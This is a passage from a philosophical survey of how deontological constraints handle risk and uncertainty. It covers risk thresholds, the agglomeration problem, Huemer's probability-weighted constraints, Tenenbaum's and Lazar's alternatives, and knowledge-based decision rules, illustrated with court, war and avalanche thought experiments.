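Criminal courts are the most important application, since they impose small risks on very many people. As Huemer's example showed, if courts convict only defendants who are at least 99.9 percent likely to be guilty, up to about ten of every 10,000 people convicted will be innocent. If the constraint allows up to a 5 percent chance that a defendant is innocent, none of the 10,000 can object that the court had too little evidence against him, because his chance of being innocent is at most 0.1 percent.

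However, the officials who set up the system know that it will punish some innocent people, and an absolutist may think this knowledge is enough to condemn them. According to an AI-generated abstract of their paper, Aboodi and colleagues answered by distinguishing intended from foreseen harm. The officials foresee that some innocent people will go to prison, but they do not intentionally violate the constraint as long as the evidence against each defendant meets the threshold.

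This use of the distinction between intending and foreseeing is more modest than the one that Jackson and Smith attacked, in which the absolutist hoped to avoid choosing a threshold at all. Here the threshold settles each trial, and the distinction is needed only to excuse the policy. The comparison with civilians who die near a bombed factory is still imperfect, because the attacker does not aim at the civilians, whereas a judge intentionally punishes every person he sentences, including the ten who happen to be innocent. The individualist has to say that the judge wrongs a defendant, in the sense relevant to subjective permissibility, only if the evidence against that defendant was too weak. If that is right, the per-person threshold provides most of the justification for the policy, and the distinction adds little.

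Huemer later restated his argument on his blog, Fake Nous, and a reader defended Anscombe's rule against knowingly punishing the innocent with a comparison to belief. A sensible person thinks that at least one of her beliefs is false, though she can't tell which. This doesn't mean she knowingly believes something false, which would be crazy. In the same way, the reader argued, one can know that one has punished some innocent person without having knowingly punished an innocent person, and only the second is unjust. Huemer argues in the post that we knowingly punish the innocent just by having a criminal justice system, and that not knowing which people are innocent makes no difference.

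### Two Rights and the limit on sequences

Patrick Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008), published in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy*, also defended the threshold. Aboodi and colleagues divided the risk among its victims, but Hawley, as Huemer understood him, used the total risk the agent imposes to limit what she may do over time. In Huemer's version, which he offered only as an approximation of Hawley's view, the threshold applies to sequences of acts as well as to single acts, so once the shooter has shot one skier she may not shoot the other.

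To assess this, we need to know when two permissible acts should also be permissible together. Sometimes they aren't, as Huemer showed with the case of Susan, who works for the bomb squad. She can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but if she cuts both, the bomb will explode and kill several people, including her. So it is permissible for her to cut either wire, but not both.

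Huemer therefore added a condition that restricts the principle to acts that are suitably independent of each other. Under the resulting principle, which he called Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong, a person may do both A and B if she may do each whether or not she does the other. Susan's case is not a counterexample, because she may not cut the red wire if she also cuts the blue one.

The principle covers what is best as well as what is permissible. When each of two acts is the best choice regardless of whether one also performs the other, performing both is best too. Huemer compared it to an axiom in the logic of obligation that the philosopher G. H. von Wright proposed in 1956. Frank Jackson had argued in 1985 against a related principle, that if one ought to do each of two things, one ought to do both. Huemer held that Jackson's counterexamples do not apply to a principle with the "whether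 or not" clauses.

A plain risk threshold conflicts with Two Rights. Under the threshold, it seems that the shooter may shoot each skier whether or not she shoots the other, but she may not shoot both. The limit on sequences removes the conflict because it implies that the shots are not morally independent. After the first shot, the second is no longer permissible, just as Susan may not cut the red wire once she has cut the blue one.

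Huemer thought this might be plausible for pairs of acts, but not for policies that cover many acts. Suppose that courts punish a defendant only if the chance that he is innocent is less than a thousandth of the threshold. With a threshold of 5 percent, the chance must be below 1 in 20,000. Even under this seemingly cautious rule, if each defendant is just below the limit, the chance of having punished someone innocent passes 5 percent after about 1,026 convictions, and after a million it is practically 100 percent. To keep the total for a million convictions under 5 percent, the chance that each defendant was innocent would have to be no more than about 1 in 20 million. The limit on sequences would therefore forbid almost any criminal justice system in a large society, unless the standard of proof or the threshold itself were absurdly high.

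The defender also has to decide whose acts belong to a sequence. If other people's acts count, a person may be forbidden to do something today because a stranger did something risky yesterday. Each jury would have to add its risk to the risks all other juries had taken, so the standard of proof would rise towards certainty as more trials took place.

If only the agent's own acts count, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. A jury with no earlier convictions could convict a defendant who is 95 percent likely to be guilty. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence would need about 99 percent, because 0.96 × 0.99 is just above 0.95. Members of the same jury might even need different standards if they had served on different juries before. In the post on Fake Nous, Huemer considers two defendants who are each 96 percent likely to be guilty.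 If one jury convicts both, there is a 7.84 percent chance that it has punished an innocent person, which is apparently a horrible injustice, yet it would be fine for two juries to convict one defendant each. Tarsney makes the same complaint about agents in general, since one person could be forbidden to take a risk that another may take, simply because she had already used up more of her lifetime "moral risk budget".

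The per-person view has none of these consequences. On this view, a defendant's claim concerns only the evidence against him, so it doesn't matter whom else the jury has convicted or how many trials the country holds.

### War Options

As Huemer stated the per-person view, an act is absolutely forbidden if the probability that it will violate any particular person's rights is above the threshold. Otherwise, sufficiently good results may justify it. He granted that this view, unlike the limit on sequences, reconciles an absolute constraint with Two Rights when the risks fall on different people. He objected mainly to its verdicts on single acts.

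He then imagined Joe, a soldier fighting a just war, who has three tactics. Each would end the war and save many times more lives than it took. Joe could shoot the enemy leader's brother, which would frighten the leader into surrendering, but there is a 10.1 percent chance that the brother is an innocent non-combatant. He could bomb a building containing 500 people, with a 10 percent chance that they are all innocent non-combatants and a 90 percent chance that they are all enemy combatants. Or he could program a computer to pick one of ten enemy cities at random, each containing a million innocent people, and destroy it with a nuclear missile. He assumed that the threshold is 10 percent and that killing non-combatants violates their rights while killing combatants does not.

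| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person or possible innocent | Expected innocent deaths | Per-person verdict at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the brother | 10.1% | 0.101 | Forbidden whatever the results |
| Bomb the building | 10% | 50 | Permitted if the results are good enough |
| Destroy a random city | 10% | 1,000,000 | Permitted if the results are good enough |

Most people would rank the tactics in the table's order, with the shooting as the least objectionable. On the per-person view, however, the bombing is preferable to the shooting, although it threatens 500 times as many people with almost the same probability. Even destroying a city is preferable to the shooting, because the computer chooses each city with a probability of only 10 percent, so no resident faces a higher risk. Huemer concluded that if Joe's only options were to shoot the brother or destroy a city, the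 view would require him to destroy a city.

Huemer could get the same result with thresholds other than 10 percent, using twenty cities for a threshold of 5 percent or a thousand for 0.1 percent. The result also does not depend on a particular list of rights. Someone who doubts that killing non-combatants violates their rights presumably accepts that torture does, and Huemer compared a 10.1 percent chance of torturing one person with the certain torture of a group of a million people chosen at random from ten such groups.

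The case is also a problem for the reader who defended Anscombe. If Joe programs the computer, he knows that he will kill a million innocent people, but there is no particular person he knows he will kill. If the difference between knowingly punishing an innocent person and knowing that one has punished some innocent person excuses courts, a parallel difference seems to excuse Joe, and it plainly shouldn't.

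A smaller example shows the same weakness. Barrington describes two commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile that has a 0.4 percent chance of going astray. If it does, Boris's missile will hit a building containing 100 civilians. Doris's will hit one of two buildings, containing 99 and 101 civilians, with equal probability. Barrington uses the case against rules that ignore any possibility below a set probability, but it also counts against the per-person view. If the threshold is 0.3 percent, Boris may not test his missile, because each of the 100 civilians runs a risk of 0.4 percent. Doris may test hers if enough good will come of it, because she exposes 200 civilians to a risk of 0.2 percent each. Yet the two tests are equally likely to kill innocent people, and each has an expected death toll of 0.4.

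### Replies to War Options

An individualist can answer that Huemer's principle wrongly applies one threshold to two kinds of doubt. The shooter in the skier case is unsure whether her target is innocent, whereas Joe, in the city case, knows that everyone he might kill is innocent and is unsure only which of them he will kill. The individualist could instead require that each person an act might kill have at most a 10 percent chance of being innocent, given that the act kills him. Anyone the missile kills in the ten cities is certain to be innocent, so this rule forbids Joe to launch it. The rule still permits shooting the skiers and convicting defendants on strong evidence. It also matches how Aboodi and colleagues framed the question, as one about how certain we must be that an act is an intentional killing of an innocent person.

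This reply deals with the worst of the three verdicts, but it still allows Joe to bomb the building and forbids him to shoot the brother. The individualist might say that any threshold will treat some very similar cases differently. An absolutist already accepts that Joe may not shoot a brother who is certainly innocent, however many lives that would save, but it is hard to accept that a difference of a tenth of a percentage point should count for more than 499 additional people. If the constraint had only finite weight, as Huemer prefers, Joe could shoot the brother.

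The revised rule can't cover accidental harm either. A pedestrian killed by a motorist is almost certainly innocent, so a rule based only on the victim's innocence would forbid driving, and the paralysis problem would return. An absolutist who also wants a constraint against accidental killing needs a different threshold for it, based on each person's chance of being killed. Cases like Joe's then reappear in another form. Suppose a factory must release a poisonous gas to prevent a larger disaster, and the wind is equally likely to carry it to any one of ten cities, each with a million people. Everyone's risk is 10 percent, and a million people will certainly die. The per-person threshold would permit this release if it would permit one that exposed a single person to a 10 percent risk.

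One might try to capture the difference by letting the number of people at risk strengthen the case against an act. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) makes a similar argument about rescue, that we ought sometimes to protect a great many people from a slight chance of serious harm, even if a few others will then certainly suffer harm of the same kind. An individualist could extend this to constraints, but then many people's small risks would together forbid what no one person's risk forbids. That would give up the idea that only individuals can object, which solved the two-skier case.

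The individualist must also explain why it should matter so much whether the agent knows who the victims are. If the computer displays the name of the city before Joe confirms the launch, each resident's risk is 100 percent when he decides, and even Huemer's version of the per-person view forbids him to confirm. If the computer launches without displaying the name, Huemer's version permits him to start the program. On this view, Joe would have a reason not to look at the screen.

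Tarsney presses this point with a series of cases, each of which seems no worse than the one before. The first case assumes that an agent may run a 1 percent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten. It then seems permissible to do so 1,000 times with different people, and to do it all at once by pressing one button. The chance of killing at least one innocent person is then about 99.996 percent, and the expected number of innocent victims is ten. In the next case, the agent's evidence makes it certain that exactly ten of the 1,000 targets are innocent, although she can't tell which. In the last, she learns their names. If pressing the button is still permissible, she may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, and absolutism is false.

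Someone who applies a 5 percent threshold to each person can accept every step but the last, since each target is 1 percent likely to be innocent until the agent learns the names. After that, ten of them are certainly innocent, and the threshold forbids pressing the button. Tarsney finds this position extremely implausible, because the agent could then kill innocent people to save many others only as long as she carefully avoided finding out who they were.

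The individualist has a reasonable answer to part of this. Evidence about particular people often changes what we may do to them. If a court learns which ten of its 10,000 prisoners are innocent, it must release those ten, even if convicting them was permissible. The individualist can also add a duty to investigate before killing or punishing anyone, so an agent who refuses to open an envelope containing the names acts wrongly by failing to investigate. But if the names cannot be discovered, the individualist must allow the agent to press the button, knowing that exactly ten innocent people will die. Someone who accepts criminal courts may not find this very surprising, since officials in a large court system have almost the same knowledge.

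### Repeated risks to the same person

Huemer thought the per-person view made some progress on the agglomeration problem, but called its reconciliation of absolutism with Two Rights imperfect. The view avoids the problem only when the combined risks fall on different people. If the threshold is 5 percent, two acts that each impose an independent 4 percent risk on the same person are individually below it, but together they impose a risk of 7.84 percent. Each act is permissible if its results are good enough, but doing both is absolutely forbidden.

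This can happen in court as well. Suppose prosecutors charge a man with two unrelated burglaries, and he is 96 percent likely to be guilty of each. He has a right not to be punished for a crime he did not commit, and convicting him of both carries a 7.84 percent chance of violating that right. If the individualist therefore forbids the second conviction, the jury problem returns on a smaller scale. After the first conviction, a jury could convict him of the other burglary only if he were about 99 percent likely to be guilty of it, and each further conviction would make the next one harder.

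Huemer allowed that these failures may seem less troubling, since several acts endanger the same person less often than they endanger different people. Such cases would not be rare among acts that risk human extinction, because every such act endangers everybody alive. But an individualist can explain the failures better than someone who holds a plain risk threshold. All the danger from the two acts falls on one man, so he can object to the total on his own behalf. This makes it more natural to say that doing the first act makes the second impermissible, and if so, the "whether or not" clauses in Two Rights are not satisfied.

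The explanation works best when the agent does not yet know how the earlier risks turned out. Suppose the agent in McKerlie's case of repeated non-offenses decides on the first day to perform all ten acts, each with a 0.9 percent risk to the same victim. The total risk is far above her 1 percent threshold, so the plan is forbidden. But if she performs one act a day and can see each evening that the victim is unharmed, on the tenth day the chance that she has harmed or will harm him is only 0.9 percent. So she may carry out the plan one day at a time, even though she was forbidden to adopt it.

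In *People in Suitcases*, Kowalczyk discusses a related view, "ex-ante deontology", which combines constraints on harming with the idea that one should act in everyone's interest where possible. Kowalczyk argues that this view also has serious problems when someone must make several decisions over time. These problems, Kowalczyk argues, force a choice between commonsense deontology and a more consequentialist morality, and Kowalczyk prefers the latter.

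The individualist also has to decide whether other people's acts count towards a victim's total risk. It hardly matters to the victim who imposes the risk, so a constraint based on what he can object to seems to include everyone's acts. But suppose that over a lifetime a million cars pass a man's house, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing him. His total risk is about 9.5 percent, so with a threshold of 5 percent some of the drivers would be acting wrongly merely because they came late. If only the agent's own acts count, a hundred people may each impose an independent 4 percent risk of death on the same man, although together they are about 98 percent likely to kill him. The individualist could treat people who plan such a thing together as a single agent. That would forbid the conspiracy, but not the same acts by a hundred people who had never heard of one another.

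## Moderate constraints whose weight scales with probability, 2010–2021

After criticising risk thresholds, Huemer recommended giving constraints only finite weight, because this allows "a natural way of dealing with risk". If the reason against an act that is certain to violate a constraint has weight W, the reason against an act that violates it with probability p has weight p × W. Huemer measured a reason's weight by how much of some simple good it takes to outweigh it. For a constraint against killing, W is therefore the number of lives that must be saved to outweigh the constraint.

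Suppose the override level is 100, so an agent may kill one innocent person only to save at least 100 others. She may then take a 1 percent risk of killing one person only if the expected benefit is at least one life saved. A 10 percent risk requires ten lives, and a 0.01 percent risk requires a hundredth of a life, such as a 1 percent chance of saving one person.

This constraint counts against every act that has any chance of killing someone, but it doesn't lead to paralysis, because it gives tiny risks almost no weight. Suppose making toast has a 1 in a billion chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. The reason against making it then weighs as much as a ten-millionth of a life, or about four minutes out of eighty years, which the benefit of breakfast arguably outweighs.

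The agglomeration problem also disappears. If each of the two skiers is 4 percent likely to be innocent, the constraint against each shot has a weight of 4 lives, and the shot saves 10. For both shots together, the weight is 8 lives and the benefit is 20. In general, if p₁ × W is less than the benefit B₁, and p₂ × W is less than B₂, then (p₁ + p₂) × W is less than B₁ + B₂. Two permissible acts therefore stay permissible together, as long as neither changes the effects of the other. The constraint's weight depends on the expected number of innocent deaths, not the chance of at least one, so it is the same whether the shooter kills both skiers in one act or two.

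The formula also ranks Joe's three tactics in the order most people would. With an override level of 100, the reasons against them weigh as much as 10.1 lives for shooting the brother, 5,000 for bombing the building and 100 million for destroying a city.

The formula has a less welcome implication for the truck driver. With 200 lives at stake and an override level of 1,000, he may cross whenever the chance of killing a child is at most 200/1,000, or 20 percent, so he may cross in July, when the chance is 10 percent. Someone who thinks he may not must either reject the formula or raise the override level above 2,000, and so refuse to kill one person even to save 2,000. Tenenbaum rejects the formula, though mainly for other reasons.

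### Constraints in a decision model

Huemer's formula follows the method of standard decision theory, which can seem biased towards consequentialism. Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, argued that decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of other ethical theories, but that some versions fit less easily, so it may not be neutral. They also asked whether a model that gives the right answers captures the motivation for a non-consequentialist theory.

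A modeller can write a constraint into such a model by describing outcomes so that they include what the agent did. An innocent person's death might count as −1 if an avalanche causes it and −100 if the agent does. She then may not kill one person to stop other people from killing five, since −100 is worse than −5. But the model still wrongly requires her to kill one person today if that would stop her from killing two tomorrow, unless the values also depend on when she acts. Tenenbaum thinks this kind of adjustment raises the awkward question of why it should matter so much that she does the killing, and does it now, if the aim is to prevent bad states of affairs.

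*What Would Lewis Do?* describes Colyvan, Cox and Steele as "more sanguine" than Jackson and Smith about non-consequentialist decision theory. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar shares their optimism but objects that they assumed the standard theory without arguing for it and ignored a central feature of deontology, that people are often permitted to do less than the best.

### Tenenbaum against multiplying

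Tenenbaum calls the general approach the multiplicative model. On this model, whether an act is subjectively right depends on the products of certain probabilities and values. It covers both Huemer's formula and Nozick's idea of a fixed limit on the product of a harm's probability and size.

He grants that risk matters. If the driver must cross because he is likely to save the town, for example, he must still cross if his chance of saving it is higher. But he thinks deontologists have no reason to go further and multiply by probabilities. Multiplying makes sense to someone who wants as much of some value as possible, such as an investor comparing expected returns. A person who refuses to lie because lying is disrespectful isn't trying to maximise anything. It is unclear why a 10 percent risk of lying should be disrespectful at all, or why it should be a tenth as disrespectful as a lie. Even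 if people who multiply commit fewer violations in the long run, that gives deontologists no reason to multiply, since they don't aim to keep the number of violations low.

Tenenbaum also finds it attractive to say that a very small difference in risk cannot make a forbidden act permissible. Suppose that someone defending himself against an attacker may impose trivial risks on a bystander but may not seriously endanger her. She is running towards his line of fire, and aiming a millimetre further east would make him slightly less likely to hit her. If the original shot is forbidden, this one seems forbidden too. The formula cannot always give that result. With an override level of 100 and one life to save, the shot becomes permissible when the risk falls to 1 percent, so at some point moving the aim by a millimetre makes a forbidden shot permissible. This seems less serious than the parallel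 objection to an absolutist's threshold. Near 1 percent the reasons for and against the shot almost balance, so it matters little which side of the line the shot falls on, whereas at an absolutist's threshold a reason that no benefit can outweigh suddenly appears.

In another case, a man in a boat can reach only one of two bays, each with three people drowning in it. His chance of arriving in time is 98 percent for the right bay and 97 percent for the left. Tenenbaum thinks he may toss a coin to give both groups a fair chance, even if there were twenty people in each bay. On the multiplicative model, the right bay is better by 0.03 expected lives with three people in each bay and by 0.2 with twenty. Tenenbaum's view is plausible for these numbers. With 1,000 people in each bay, however, tossing a coin would save five fewer people in expectation than going right, and the view becomes harder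 to defend.

Tenenbaum's comparison of driving with shooting is a stronger objection. He imagines that he is a below-average driver and a phenomenally bad shot, so a passenger is more likely to die riding with him than if he fired a few bullets at the passenger from ten metres away. Shooting at someone counts as endangering him, but giving him a lift does not, even if the purpose of both is to make a baby laugh. A formula based only on the chance of death would make the shooting the lesser wrong. Its defender can add a separate penalty for the disrespect involved in shooting at someone, but then much of the explanation no longer depends on the probability.

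Tenenbaum proposes instead that duties govern intentional actions, so uncertainty changes which actions an agent can perform, not how much each one weighs. If a host's guest is vegetarian, his duty is to serve her a vegetarian meal. If he doesn't know whether she is, he has to find out, and a good guess based on her having always lived in Texas isn't enough. Similarly, a man may remember promising his wife something but forget what it was. Tenenbaum denies that he ought to buy yogurt just because that is slightly more likely than anything else to be what he promised. He should try to find out what it was. If he can't, he can no longer intentionally keep the promise, though he may owe her an apology or some other help.

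Tenenbaum illustrates his approach to risky acts with three rules. One ought not to kill, one may endanger a life only to secure a very significant good, and one may impose trivial risks to secure small goods. Killing, endangering and imposing a trivial risk are different kinds of act, and the boundaries between them are vague. These rules permit a high-speed chase to stop a murderer, but not the same chase to make another driver apologise.

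The sample rules don't explain his verdict on the truck. He thinks the driver may not endanger the children in July, even though feeding a starving town is surely a very significant good. To forbid that crossing, he would need a rule on which some goods are too small to justify some dangers. Such a rule is hard to state without comparing the size of the good with the size of the danger, as the multiplicative model does.

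Tenenbaum also accepts that each act in a series can be permissible although the whole series is not. He describes a man who takes his dog to work, where one unknown colleague is severely allergic. She is in danger only if she and the dog get stuck in a lift together, so he may bring the dog. Then he becomes the building's lift operator. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000 per ride, the chance of at least one accident in 50,000 rides is about 39 percent. Each ride is as safe as before, but Tenenbaum thinks bringing the dog every day is a different act and is wrong. A defender of the formula can reply that if 50,000 rides with the dog are too dangerous for what they achieve, then each ride is slightly too dangerous, and we excuse the occasional one because the wrong is so small.

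### Lazar's decision theory for deontologists

Lazar thinks deontologists can still multiply by probability if they reject the requirement to choose the act with the highest expected value. He agrees with Tenenbaum that they can't justify multiplying by appealing to long-run results. He also rejects another common justification, that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality can be represented as maximising expected value. One axiom is that if A is preferable to B and B to C, then A is preferable to C. Against it, Lazar cites Frances Kamm's example of someone who may play golf rather than take a great personal risk to save a drowning child, and may save the child rather than keep an appointment, but may not play golf rather than keep the appointment.

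He keeps two claims from the standard theory. Ranking is the claim that the reasons for and against an act are at least roughly comparable. Linear Discounting, a more general form of Huemer's formula, is the claim that each reason counts in proportion to its probability.

Lazar defends Ranking by arguing that incomparable reasons would cause paralysis. Suppose we could not compare saving a national park's natural beauty with the wrongness of killing an innocent person. If saving the park nevertheless outweighed a 1 percent risk of killing someone, we could raise the risk until the two were roughly equal, and that would tell us how the park compares with a killing after all. Reasons that are incomparable when certain must therefore stay incomparable at any probability. Since almost any choice has some chance of involving such reasons, we could hardly ever compare our options.

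His main argument for Linear Discounting is that adjusting the weights can produce any verdict that adjusting the probabilities can. Probabilities represent what we have reason to believe, so a moral reason to treat a risk as especially serious should affect the weight instead. This gives him an answer to Tenenbaum's shooting case, where the extra wrong is disrespect.

Lazar argues from three trolley cases that there must be more than one scale of moral reasons. A man may turn a trolley away from ten people towards two. If one trolley threatens ten people and another threatens his son, and he can stop only one, he may save his son. But he may not save his son by turning a trolley towards two people. These verdicts conflict on a single scale, because saving ten would matter more than not killing two, and saving the son would matter at least as much as saving ten, so he could kill two to save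 his son. Lazar explains the verdicts by distinguishing reasons that justify an act from reasons that require it. The reason to save ten people can justify killing two, but it cannot require a father to let his son die, whereas the reason not to kill two people can.

He offers two rules that allow such options. The first, COST, makes an act subjectively permissible if no alternative is better in expectation, or if each better alternative either would demand an unreasonably greater sacrifice from the agent or is better only because it would benefit her. For example, she may decline to save a stranger at a 10 percent risk to her own life, even though trying would be better by 0.9 expected lives. The more general rule, RJ, permits an act if the probability-weighted reasons that require her not to do it are absent or outweighed by the reasons in its favour, including reasons that can justify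 the act but not require it.

Lazar admits that both rules fit badly with the common deontological belief that no number of headaches could justify letting someone die. A sick man who needs treatment might survive without it, and the headaches count in the possibilities where he does. Once we multiply by the probabilities and add up, enough headaches can outweigh his chance of death. Lazar says that a complicated principle can avoid this result, and that deontologists could also give up the belief. The toast example depends on the same point, since it assumes that a pleasant breakfast can be worth a tiny fraction of somebody's life.

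### Riskier killings

In Huemer's formula, a killing has the same weight however likely it was. Lazar (2017) argues in *Risky Killing* that this is false. In his example, Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version there was no sign of anyone, and the chance that the building was occupied was 1 percent. In another she heard a voice that might have been a television, and the chance was 80 percent. Lazar holds that the second killing was a worse wrong in light of all the facts. The usual view is that the two killings were equally bad, and that Allie is only more to blame for the second, or that it was wrong only given her evidence.

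One of his arguments concerns respect. By going ahead at an 80 percent risk, Allie values not killing someone at no more than 1.25 times the commercial gain. By going ahead at a 1 percent risk, she might value it at up to 100 times the gain. The other argument concerns security, which Lazar understands as being safe from wrongful harm without depending on luck. Someone willing to proceed at 80 percent would also proceed at every lower risk, so Bruce's survival depended much more on luck. Lazar says the same of intentional killing. If a revolver has 1,000 chambers, a murderer wrongs her victim more by loading 999 of them than by loading one, even though he dies either way.

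A constraint's weight would then rise with p, which makes low risks count for relatively less. It may also bring back a mild form of the agglomeration problem. Lazar gives no figures, but suppose that the constraint against killing an innocent person weighs 100 + 100p lives, that each skier is 4.7 percent likely to be innocent, and that each avalanche threatens five people. If the skiers are shot separately, the constraint weighs about 4.9 lives against each shot, which saves five, so both shots are permissible. If one trigger fires both rifles, the chance of killing an innocent person is about 9.2 percent and each such killing weighs about 109 lives. The constraint then weighs about 10.3 lives against an act that saves ten, so the act is impermissible.

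Using each skier's own chance of being innocent would remove this difference. Lazar leans the other way, though he calls his view unsettled. He thinks that if Allie knew that exactly one of ten people might be in the building, each equally likely, she would wrong Bruce just as much as if Bruce were the only person who might be there.

### When averting the catastrophe is uncertain

Someone considering whether to break a moderate constraint to avert a catastrophe rarely knows that doing so will work. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, a master's thesis defending moderate constraints, quotes Nagel's suggestion that one may kill an innocent person if it is the only way to prevent, say, fifty deaths. The suggestion doesn't specify how likely the killing must be to prevent those deaths.

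Huemer's formula extends to cases where killing one person has a probability q of saving N others. The killing weighs W and the expected benefit is q × N, so under the formula the agent may kill if q × N is at least W. With an override level of 100, a killing that has a 10% chance of saving the others is permissible only if there are at least 1,000 of them.

| Chance that the killing saves the others | How many others must be at stake |
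|---|---|
| 100% | 100 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 1% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 80 million | 8 billion |

The last row covers roughly everyone alive, so a 1 in 80 million chance of preventing human extinction would justify killing an innocent person. Raising the override level to a million only changes the required chance to 1 in 8,000, and counting future generations lowers it again. As long as W is finite, a tiny chance of averting a large enough catastrophe will justify the violation. The feature that avoids paralysis also causes this problem, because a reason that shrinks in proportion to its probability never reaches zero.

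Lazar's two rules differ on whether the agent must then kill. Under COST, she must, unless killing would require too great a sacrifice from her or is better only because it benefits her. Under RJ, saving lives may justify killing without requiring it. For example, each life saved might count as 1 towards permitting a killing but only as one half towards requiring it. With an override level of 100, she could choose whether to kill if the expected number saved were between 100 and 200, but would have to kill if it were above 200.

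Nagel's own proviso is much stricter. Cook quotes him as allowing violations only when the considerations in favour are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". This would rule out killing for a remote chance of preventing a catastrophe. Taken literally, it would also forbid killing one person for a 90 percent chance of saving everyone alive. But it is a single phrase, and Nagel doesn't specify a probability.

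Setting any minimum chance also creates a difficulty that Huemer found in lexical views. Suppose nobody may kill for less than a 1 percent chance of averting extinction, and two killings would each have an independent 0.9 percent chance of averting it. Each killing is forbidden whether or not the agent commits the other, but together they have a 1.79 percent chance of success, so she may commit both. This violates the principle Huemer called Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right, the companion of Two Rights.

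Cook discusses a case from Larry Alexander in which the police may torture an innocent person only if doing so saves at least 100 lives. A terrorist has hidden exactly 100 hostages, and the police torture his innocent mother to make him reveal where they are. Cook argues that if he stops talking after fifty are safe, the torture was never permissible, because it did not save 100. That verdict depends on facts the police learn only afterward, and they need one they can use beforehand. Under the formula, if they are 99 percent sure that the torture will save all the hostages and will otherwise save none, they expect to save 99 and may not begin.

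Lazar raises two further questions that bear on tiny chances but settles neither. The first is how averse to risk a moral agent should be. If a villain offers a choice between a coin that kills either two people or nobody and a die that certainly kills one of them, the expected number of deaths is one either way, but a cautious agent prefers the die. Lazar suggests that we should be more cautious when the worst case is very bad. That would give extinction extra weight, so an even smaller chance of preventing it could justify killing. The second is whether outcomes whose probabilities we know fairly precisely should count for more than those whose probabilities we can only guess. This would give a certain death more weight relative to a catastrophe of uncertain probability, but Lazar reports it only as a view that many people would defend.

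Tenenbaum's approach suggests a different answer, though he doesn't develop it. Killing someone to avert a catastrophe and killing someone on the off chance of averting one could be different kinds of act, governed by different rules. A defender of this view would still have to specify how unlikely success must be for a killing to count as the second kind.

One could also ignore possibilities below some small probability. Lazar objects that the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In his example, a firefighter who wants to start a controlled burn may ignore anything less than 1 percent likely. If there is a 3 percent chance that the weather will turn dangerous, she must take it into account. But she could divide that chance into four changes of wind and temperature, each 0.75 percent likely, and ignore them all.

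## Acting on knowledge, and ignoring small probabilities, 2014–2022

A constraint that weakens in proportion to the risk still counts slightly against every act that might harm someone. In ordinary life, people disregard most such risks. A woman driving to the shops doesn't weigh the tiny chance of killing a pedestrian against the benefit of the trip. She might justify ignoring the risk by saying that she knows she won't kill anyone on the way, if she does know it. Or she might treat any sufficiently improbable harm as if it could not happen.

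### Isaacs on duty and knowledge

Suppose a man holds one of a million tickets in a fair lottery with a large prize. His ticket will almost certainly lose, but it would be absurd for him to conclude that he should sell it for a cent. One natural explanation is that he doesn't know it will lose, and people should act on what they know. *Do We Really Need a Knowledge-Based Decision Theory?*, by Fassio and Gao, examines the case for a theory of rational choice built on this idea.

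Isaacs (2014), in *Duty and knowledge*, brought knowledge into the debate about constraints. As Tarsney reports the principle, an agent may choose a morally risky option only if she knows that it would not be an act of a prohibited kind. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, and Lazar both note that Isaacs does not endorse the principle himself. Absolutists might still welcome it, since it sets a standard for risky acts without choosing a probability threshold.

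The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* distinguishes rules under which one may act only if one knows something from stronger rules under which one may act if and only if one knows it. The principle Tarsney reports is of the weaker kind, so it forbids shooting the skier on a guess but never implies that anyone may shoot. To derive permissions, an absolutist needs a stronger version, under which an agent who knows that her act doesn't violate the constraint may set the constraint aside and weigh the act's other effects.

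The stronger version gives plausible verdicts in Jackson and Smith's skier case. If the skier has left a signed confession, most of us would say that the shooter knows he is a murderer. There is a remote chance that she is wrong, but we usually credit people with knowledge despite such chances, so she may shoot. If she has only a hunch, she may not shoot, however many people are below.

Statistical evidence is a harder case for the knowledge rule. Suppose that 100 people in identical jackets are on the mountain, 99 of them belong to a gang trying to start the avalanche, and the shooter sees one of the hundred about to start it but can't tell which one. The chance that this person is the one innocent tourist is 1 percent. Suppose also that the skier with the confession is 2 percent likely to be innocent, because people sometimes forge confessions. A 5 percent threshold permits both shots.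 The knowledge rule permits the shot based on the confession but apparently forbids the other, because the shooter, like the man with the lottery ticket, knows only the odds. Similarly, many people would not convict a man merely because 99 of the 100 people present took part in the crime. But the rule then forbids the shot that is less likely to kill an innocent person, which would be hard to justify to the ten people in the avalanche's path.

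Much everyday risk also resembles a lottery. Suppose 10 million people drive today and ten of them will each kill a pedestrian. Each driver has a 1 in a million chance of being one of the ten, the same as the ticket's chance of winning. If the man doesn't know that his ticket will lose, it is unclear how any driver knows that she won't kill anyone. If she doesn't know this, even the weaker principle forbids her to drive, and the paralysis problem returns. A defender could answer that the driver has evidence about herself in particular, such as good eyesight and a dry road, while the man has only the odds. But some of the ten will have had good eyesight and dry roads too.

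### Knowledge and combined acts

The knowledge rule seems most promising as a response to the agglomeration problem. High probability does not carry over from single claims to their combination. If two skiers are each 96 percent likely to be guilty, and these probabilities are independent, the chance that both are guilty is only 92.16 percent. Knowledge does seem to carry over, a feature philosophers call closure. If the shooter knows that the man on the first mountain is a murderer and knows the same of the man on the second, she can put the two facts together and know that both are murderers. If closure holds and knowledge is enough for permission, two permissible shots remain permissible as a pair.

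Tarsney says the principle is closely related to the threshold view, provided that knowledge requires a minimum degree of belief. That condition undermines the solution. If knowledge requires 95 percent confidence, a shooter who is 96 percent confident about each of two men may know of each that he is guilty, but she cannot know that both are. The absolutist must then either give up closure or deny that knowledge requires a minimum probability.

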